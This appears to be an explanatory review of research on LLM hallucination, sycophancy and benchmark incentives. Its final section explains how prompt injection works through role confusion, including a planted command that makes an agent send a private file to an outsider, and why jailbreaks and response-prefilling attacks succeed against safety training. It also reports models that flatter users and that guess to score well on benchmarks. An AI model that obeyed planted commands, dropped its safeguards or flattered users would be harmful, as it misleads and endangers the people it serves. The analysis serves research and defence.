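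Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the training answers to facts the model did not know with "I don't know". With early stopping and a training set in which half the facts were unknown, the model trained on the original data answered every test question and got 43.0 percent right. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 percent and wrong ones from 57 to about 22 percent. A hospital would presumably accept that trade-off, but the second model would score lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

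Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, found that fine-tuning on unknown facts also reduced accuracy in the newer models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They recovered part of the lost accuracy by steering a single feature in the models fine-tuned only on unknown facts. Fine-tuning had therefore left at least some of the models' earlier knowledge in the weights but made it harder to retrieve, which partly explains the loss.

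Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies to control which facts were new. Learning new facts weakened the models' attention to the person's name in the question, which resembles what Ferrando and colleagues saw when they strengthened the unknown-name feature. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored this attention and reduced errors. The damage was worst when every fact of one type, such as people's university subjects, was new.

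Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, think the main cause is that new facts overwrite a model's answers for similar names. For example, learning that a made-up place called "Bergadena" is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. They taught a model the countries of made-up places, some with realistic names and others with random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by at most 4 with the codes. They doubt that a learned habit of guessing is the main cause, because a general habit should have done similar damage in both cases. This is fairly convincing, although a model could also learn to guess only about things that look like place names.

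In the main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 15 points on facts the model had known. Penalizing the model when its outputs drifted from those of an earlier copy reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. So developers can avoid most of this damage. These studies mostly count any wrong answer as a hallucination and don't teach the model to abstain, so they provide more evidence about lost facts than about the circuit that decides whether to answer.

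### How one false statement leads to others

A model's own earlier output shapes what it writes next. After the words "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", the most likely continuation is a title, whether or not the model has learned one. If the model makes up a title and the user then asks what the paper found, the model continues from text that includes the made-up attribution.

Suppose the medical assistant gives a 60 percent probability to the correct interval between doses and 40 percent to a wrong one. In 40 percent of conversations it writes the wrong interval, then generates the daily schedule and missed-dose advice from text that contains the error. It can't delete the error, but it can still write a correction.

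An experiment by Kazei suggests that the opening words of a response influence whether a model abstains but don't determine it. Kazei changed Qwen3-1.7B's activations just before the first word of its false answers. The model then always began as if to abstain, but it completed only about a third of these responses as abstentions and otherwise went back to answering. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations produced abstentions equally often. The opposite change turned most abstentions into false answers but left correct answers intact, so it affected how the model began and not the facts it had learned. The experiment concerns openings typical of abstentions, and a model may be less likely to abandon a false claim once it has begun one.

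Catching an invention before the model builds on it is useful. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. As the model writes each token, the probe estimates the probability that the token is part of an invented name or other entity.

### Detecting errors from disagreement

A model that is guessing often guesses differently each time. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test. They sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning and measure how widely the answers are spread. In the simplest version, if a share $p_i$ of the answers falls in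 group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, a split of seven to three gives about 0.61, and ten different answers give about 2.30.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer is true. A simplified version needs only a model's outputs, so it can run on any current model, but the 0.790 average comes from older LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models.

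*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tests a gate that uses a score to force a model to abstain. The score combines three measures, each between 0 and 1: agreement among three answers ($A$), stability when the question is reworded ($P$) and word overlap with a supplied source ($C$). The gate blocks an answer if $1 - (A+P+C)/3$ exceeds 0.55. Hintsanen compared the gate with instructing the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, using 50 questions and three older OpenAI models.

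| Hallucination rate | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The instruction accounted for most of the effect here, but it also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each abstain on one of the ten questions they should have answered. The gate was more useful when a model followed instructions poorly. On 100 further questions with no source text, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained 62 times with the instruction and 100 times with the gate. But that test counted every answer as a failure, including true ones, so it doesn't show that the gate can distinguish true answers from false ones.

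The gate performed poorly when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still answered 70 percent of these questions because they consistently relied on one source. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a score of 0.54, just under the threshold.

### Errors that never vary

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this failure. It called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's main answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than chance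 because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while correct answers sometimes vary a little and so are rated more likely to be wrong.

Probes did better. They scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of questions. The scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 on a different set of questions. Ferrando and colleagues got 0.73 from a single feature in an older Gemma model. That feature is also active in ordinary text about things undisclosed or under investigation.

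Some of this accuracy may come from the question rather than an internal signal of knowledge. A probe can score well by learning that questions about recent events tend to get wrong answers. When Kazei compared probes for correctness with classifiers given only the question, the probes scored at most about 3 points higher on Qwen3-1.7B. The advantage was much larger on Llama 3.2 3B, and most of it carried over to other sets of questions. Given this difference between small models, developers can't assume that a probe will work on a current model without testing it there.

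A second model can help, because different models tend to have different fixed errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding a probe that reads a second model's activations raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 to 72 billion weights, Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend has continued, repeated sampling will miss a larger share of current models' errors. A patient who asks the medical assistant the same question twice, to be safe, could get the same wrong dose both times.

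## Why confident errors survive alignment training, and how often they occur

Alignment training could prevent some of these errors by rewarding a model for abstaining when it is unsure. But a model that abstains more can score lower on a benchmark that counts only right answers, as happened in the relabelling experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading is a large part of why released models still hallucinate.

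### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that abstains scores zero, so guessing raises its expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models, one that abstains whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, and a similar one that guesses instead of abstaining. The model that guesses scores higher, so a developer who chooses training methods by their benchmark results will tend to end up with a model like it.

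"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. Nine give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a 10-point scale, and its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Several of the others also use a language model as the grader, and these graders may occasionally mark a confident wrong guess as correct.

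Their proposed remedy is to put a confidence target, $t$, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t} ,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, which is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.) A model that is 60 percent confident can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from a guess, so it should abstain. Under plain grading, the same guess is worth +0.6. With a target of 0.9, the penalty rises to 9.

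Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea and have been used in India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state a confidence target, the level of confidence above which the model should answer. Without a stated target, the model has to settle on some level of caution, and no single level is best for every penalty. Stating the target lets one model do well at every target by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is too low. They call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets. They also want the targets in mainstream benchmarks, because a cautious model that does best on a specialised hallucination test still loses on all the others.

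Two OpenAI models illustrate the trade-off on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that the older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it is wrong almost three times as often. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. With the three-point penalty, the scores would be −201 and −56. A program that always outputs "I don't know" would score higher than both, at 0, although the models might have abstained more if their instructions had mentioned a penalty.

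The drop in GPT-4's calibration after reinforcement learning, mentioned earlier, also fits this argument. But it is a result from one model, now more than three years old, and benchmark grading may not have caused it.

The incentive argument is convincing about what a model would do if it maximised its score, but it is less clear how much actual hallucination the argument explains. Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which changing the grading reduced a model's hallucinations, and they acknowledge that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. Evaluations have their effect through the choices of developers, who are free to accept a lower accuracy score. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, did so with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

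Confidence targets also can't prevent errors that a model makes with high confidence. If the medical assistant assigns a 95 percent probability to a wrong dose, it will state that dose whether the target is 75 or 90 percent. The errors that Tan and colleagues found repeated in all 15 samples may well be of this kind. Better grading would mainly reduce errors that a model makes with lower confidence.

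### Training models to please people

Alignment training can also make a model sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the answers people prefer more probable, and people often prefer agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after its release because users complained that the chatbot enthusiastically approved any idea they had, even a plainly harmful one. The Russian journalist Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that OpenAI admitted it had relied too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes.

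Sycophancy differs from guessing because the model may be able to give the right answer. If a patient asks the medical assistant whether antibiotics cure flu, it may correctly say no. If the patient instead writes that antibiotics have always cured their flu and that their doctor is being difficult, a sycophantic assistant may agree. Neither more medical knowledge nor a rule about abstaining when unsure would prevent this.

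A study published in *Science* in March 2026 tested 11 leading AI systems and found all of them sycophantic to some degree (Fortune, 2026). The models often endorsed what users had done in conflicts with other people, even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour (Stanford University, 2026). Much of this is bad advice rather than false statement, so a hallucination benchmark would miss it. The study also found that people trusted and preferred the AI more when it justified their convictions. This gives developers a commercial reason to leave sycophancy in place, much as accuracy-only leaderboards give them a reason to let models guess.

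Developers can reduce sycophancy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two OpenAI models in the ChatGPT interface and found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and less likely to reinforce delusions, though both behaviours remained at substantial levels in the updated models. The researchers also tested the same API endpoint (the connection other companies' software uses to reach a model) twice, two months apart, and found that the behaviour had reversed completely. A hospital that tests its assistant for sycophancy could therefore be using one that behaves quite differently a few months later.

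The best evidence that training for agreeableness can cause factual errors comes from a University of Oxford experiment, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Researchers trained five language models to give warmer responses and compared each with its original version. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models promoted conspiracy theories, gave incorrect medical advice, and were significantly more likely to confirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness.

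Each warm model was compared with its own original, so the extra errors probably came from the warmth training rather than some other difference between models. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants, whose developers can train for accuracy and warmth together. The most worrying finding for a hospital is that the warm models did as well as before on standard tests. A hospital that asked its supplier for a kinder assistant could rerun the usual benchmarks and see no change, even though frightened patients were getting worse answers.

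### Wrong answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, provides the most useful figures on factual recall for the models of late 2026. The first version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields including health, law and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, drops the questions that had become too easy.

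The benchmark has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the same as grading with a confidence target of 0.5. The hallucination rate needs more care, because its denominator leaves out every question the model got right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}} .$$

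It measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one, when it could have abstained.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, leads on accuracy with 79 percent and on net score with 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12 percent of questions incorrectly. The remaining 9 percent are partial answers or abstentions. When it doesn't give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one about 57 percent of the time (12/21). This is its hallucination rate, and rounding in the published scores could put it anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.

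Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 4 percent, but its accuracy must be well below Fable's. Versions of Fable have the three best net scores, the third of which is 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Given its hallucination rate, it must have answered at most about 66 percent of the questions correctly, and abstained or answered only partly on at least roughly a third.

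Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. Suppose Carbon's accuracy is 60 percent, which would make about 1.6 percent of its answers wrong. If each wrong answer loses one point, Fable scores 67 and Carbon about 58. With a three-point penalty, Fable scores 43 and Carbon about 55, and with a nine-point penalty, Fable scores −29 and Carbon about 46. A student who wants help with a quiz might prefer Fable. For drug doses, a hospital would probably want a model that behaves like Carbon, or a version of Fable that abstains more when its instructions state a high penalty.

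The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion weights, judging by its name. This fits a point Kalai and colleagues make about small models. A model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate without being useful.

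The scores have improved a great deal in a year. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025) in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 or 26 percent (the announcement gives both figures). The rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high. The change of questions in version 1.1 can't explain the rise in net scores, because most models score lower on that version than on the original.

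The improvement also does not seem to come from models having seen the answers. The company has published a tenth of the original questions, and developers could have trained on those, deliberately or not. But across the 86 models it tested at the launch of version 1.1, the average net score on public questions was within 0.2 points of the score on private ones.

### What search changes

Models that can search the web don't have to rely on memory, which has made some older benchmarks almost too easy to be informative. With web search, GPT-5-thinking got 95.1 percent on SimpleQA, and about 3 percent of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and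 the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims.

An automated judge then looks up each cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks two things: whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge marks a whole response as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search had these hallucination rates:

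| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, but the rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding. These models are about a year old, so the percentages don't describe Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, but the pattern of failures is still informative.

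On the research questions, search made invented sources much less common, cutting the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Claude and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT. It reduced unsupported content much less. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5 percent of Claude's claims and 51.6 percent of GPT's. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text, which the models couldn't open when it was a PDF. In a hospital, such an error might be a link to a real guideline next to a dose that the guideline doesn't contain, and a patient who clicked the link and saw the right title would probably be reassured.

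An unsupported claim isn't always false. A model can state a true fact but cite the wrong paper, and without search it has to produce citations from memory, which most doctors couldn't do either. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9 percent of the time about whether the source supported the content, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. The high rates of unsupported claims are therefore better evidence that models cite unreliably than of how many false beliefs a reader would pick up.

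Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce hallucination. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4 percent with reasoning off, 28.8 percent at the low setting, 33.5 percent at medium and 25.7 percent at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45 percent at every setting. Models that reason for longer tend to write more detailed answers, with more claims that can be wrong.

In tasks that required citations, models hallucinated more as conversations grew longer. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again later, as one would expect when a model continues from its own mistakes. In coding tasks, models hallucinated less as conversations went on. Those conversations usually began with a broad request and narrowed to a specific fix, which left less room for invention.

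Fan and colleagues also separately tested models on 350 short questions, some about obscure things and some about things they had made up. Models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. This matches the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppresses the tendency to decline to answer even if the model lacks the fact. For the medical assistant, a question about an obscure but real drug may be more dangerous than one about a drug that doesn't exist.

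Search can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested how models respond to retrieved documents that were once correct but are now out of date. Without retrieval, GPT-5.5 answered between 92 and 100 percent of the questions correctly. After receiving one outdated document, it abandoned 74 (89 percent) of the 83 medical answers it had previously got right. Models abandoned correct answers to software questions less often, at rates between 17 and 35 percent, and larger models did no better than small ones. The experiment did not measure how often search engines return outdated documents, but medical advice changes and superseded guidelines stay online for years.

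Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing conclusive, accuracy-only grading still rewards a confident answer over admitting that the search failed.

### Easy questions, asked many times

All of these benchmarks use difficult questions, but most of a hospital's patients will ask easier ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on November 24, 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task.

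*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top five models got between 96 and 98 percent of the prompts right on a single try, and that all five reached 100 percent when allowed four tries. But when a family of prompt versions counted only if the model got every version right on every try, their average dropped to 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent, which means it made at least one mistake in about one family out of 13. GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came next.

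These models can do the tasks, but not every time. The 85.8 percent figure probably makes them look worse than they would on everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once. Images account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so many of the failures aren't hallucinations in the usual sense. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. Developers should therefore worry more about a medical assistant that reads photographs of pill packets than about one that only answers typed questions.

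*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines how consistent chatbots are in ordinary use. Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The answers to many questions were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some chatbots presented outdated rules as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The study can't give an overall error rate, because 22 questions are too few and Full Fact chose them for their public importance. In a hospital, a similar error might give a patient in Scotland the prescription charges for England, with no sign that they differ.

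### Why the rates can't be compared

Fan and colleagues mention that GPT-5 family models without search have a hallucination rate of around 1 percent on LongFact, an older benchmark for long answers. On their own benchmark, HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking without search has a rate of 64.8 percent. Both figures can be correct because LongFact covers well-documented topics, whereas HalluHard concentrates on obscure ones and requires a source that supports each claim.

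Even on one test, the rate depends on what one divides by. The SimpleQA results for OpenAI's two models give three quite different sets of percentages:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions the model answered | 76% | 54% |
| Questions the model didn't get right | 99% | 33% |

The last row uses the same denominator as AA-Omniscience. A journalist could accurately report gpt-5-thinking-mini's hallucination rate as 26, 33 or 54 percent, depending on the denominator. A hospital predicting how many patients will get a false answer needs the 26 percent figure. The 54 percent figure leaves out the questions on which the model abstained, so it is the one a patient needs when deciding whether to believe an answer.

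The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. If 30 percent of claims fail and the failures are independent, about 83 percent of responses with five claims contain at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but it would still be far above 30 percent. HalluHard's averages combine claim-level rates for three subjects with response-level rates for coding.

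Fable's 12 percent counts wrong answers from memory to short questions, while the 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with search counts unsupported claims in long conversations. The difference between them therefore does not show that Anthropic has cut hallucination by more than half. Neither figure predicts the error rate for a particular hospital's patients.

### What has improved since 2023

A fairer way to measure progress is to run the same test on older and newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings about LLMs. They repeated each study's set-up on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect was left. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had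 grown stronger.

Invented references are among the expired findings. In a 2023 study, 55 percent of the works cited by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, didn't exist. When Queen and Zou repeated the study with the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made any up. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, describes the rate for the leading models as at or near zero. Models have also mostly stopped miscounting letters and dropping a correct answer when a user challenges it. A finding counts as expired based on the trend across all models, so it can still hold for an individual one.

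A lower error rate per answer doesn't guarantee fewer errors overall, because people use the models far more. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in nonexistent references after LLMs came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Those papers relied on models from 2025 and earlier, so the count may fall as authors switch to newer ones. The false references already published will remain in the literature, where later authors and models can copy them.

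Hallucinations about specialised subjects and invented names for software packages have declined but not disappeared. This is roughly what the theory of rare facts would predict. Developers can train a model not to make up references, and search can supply real ones, but a fact that appears in a single case report is still hard to learn and to find.

Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception no longer hold, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged. But one of the three findings that grew stronger is that models give more praise to things the user likes. A current AI medical assistant is therefore more likely than earlier ones to insist on the right dose when a patient disputes it, but perhaps also more likely to praise a treatment plan because the patient likes it.

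## Why safety-trained models give way to adversarial inputs

The error rates reported so far mostly come from tests where the user wants a correct answer. An attacker wants the model to fail and can keep rewording an input until it does. Leading models refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, but the same request can succeed in another form. Some causes lie in how models receive text, and others in what safety training changes.

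### One stream of text

The medical assistant's input comes from the developer, the hospital, the patient and the web. Developers separate these sources with role tags, special tokens that label text as, for example, the user's message or a tool's output. But the tags are part of the same token sequence as the text they label. The model must learn their meaning in training, and nothing in the standard architecture forces it to treat a web page as information rather than as a command. David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable" deputy, after "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting for them.

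In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags matter inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained probes to tell from the model's activations which tag enclosed a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. When the tags were correct, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent without tags and 85 percent when tags labelled the whole conversation as the user's words.

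They found the same thing on a larger scale in four open models. Text written in a user's style got a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, even inside tags that marked it as tool output. So these models' internal representation of who is speaking depends far more on the text's style, which an attacker can easily change, than on its tags, which the attacker can't change.

How strongly a model registered a planted command as user text also predicted whether the attack worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outsider, Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the framing of the text around it. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 percent of the time when it registered most strongly. They conclude that current models resist injections mainly by memorising known attack patterns.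 That may be too sweeping, since they probed only models with 20 to 120 billion weights, but it would explain why models that do well on a fixed set of attacks still fail against new ones.

One remedy is to train the model harder on who outranks whom. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's order of authority a precise form. Start with $B_0$, the set of all possible responses, and go through the parties from the highest authority to the lowest. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that party $i$ would accept, then

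$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both sets,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a hospital forbids its model from sending records to outsiders, and a patient asks the model to summarize a web page that contains an instruction to email the patient's records to a stranger. The model should ignore that instruction because no response can satisfy both the hospital and the page. But if the page only asks for a kind word about a supplement, some summaries would satisfy the hospital, the patient and the page. A rule that tells the model to ignore only conflicting instructions would then, read literally, have it follow the page's instruction.

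To train GPT-5-Mini on this rule, the researchers had another model write conflicting low-authority messages and used a program to check which instruction GPT-5-Mini obeyed. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model's responses, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, so the model still failed about one time in eight or nine. The drawbacks were small. For example, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66 percent of the time, down from 71 percent.

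Another remedy changes the architecture. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding whether it comes from the patient or a web page. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of all data tokens, such as those from the web page, by splitting each list into pairs and turning each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The model can then distinguish data tokens from instructions starting at its first layer, and no wording on the page can alter that.

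They trained models of 7 to 13 billion weights with and without the rotation, using no examples of attacks. On four sets of planted instructions, the rotation cut the attacks' average success rate from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, from 15.3 to 8.8, from 45.6 to 28.1 and from 45 to 36. That is a real gain from a simple change, but it doesn't separate instructions from data the way a database does. The rotated tokens still pass through the same layers as the instructions and have to influence the output, or the model couldn't summarise them. The software must also identify in advance which text is data, which is easy for a web page and harder for an email that a patient pastes into the chat.

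### Competing aims and uneven coverage

Jailbreaks would exist even if models always recognised who had the authority to instruct them, because users have that authority. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two explanations for them that researchers still use.

Safety-trained models give way to adversarial inputs partly because the aims of their training compete. Developers train a model to follow instructions and penalise it for refusing harmless ones, but they also train it to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a harmful request so that the first kind of training has more influence than the second, for instance by presenting the request as research or education. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that preference models, which score answers during training, got worse at judging harmlessness when trained mainly on helpfulness, and vice versa.

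The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a wide range of languages, formats and subjects, while safety training uses far less data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training tends to overfit to that data. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in a language that its safety training hardly covered, and answer it instead of refusing.

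Developers can narrow the gap in coverage by adding more varied examples. The conflict between aims is harder to train away, because the right response may depend on facts that the model can't check. If someone who claims to be a nurse asks the medical assistant which overdoses are fatal, the best answer for a real nurse could be dangerous to give to someone who is lying.

### Safety in the first few words

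Safety training can give weak protection even against requests it covers well. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined where in a response a safety-trained model differs from its base model. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They then gave both models each request and the first $k-1$ tokens of its harmful answer, and compared the models' probabilities for token $k$.

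Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)} ,$$

where $v$ runs over every token that could come next. It is zero if the models agree. If the base model gives a refusing word a probability of 10 percent, the safety-trained model gives it 96 percent, and a single alternative takes the rest, it is about 2.05. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

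In a related test, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. The same change lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had already learned that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get almost all of its effect by making such an opening likely.

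Safety training might change little beyond the opening of a response. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking the first factor, even if the second stays at 1. Ordinary training data do little to prevent this, because people who write example answers don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model soon begins nearly all its responses to harmful requests with a refusal, so it is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

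Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama 2 chat model to recover. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time the model learned to refuse immediately, and otherwise it learned to refuse after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The new model diverged from the base model much further into a response, and attacks succeeded less often:

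| What the attack exploits | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A response that already begins with 5 to 40 harmful tokens | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
| An optimised string of text in the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for picking tokens at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

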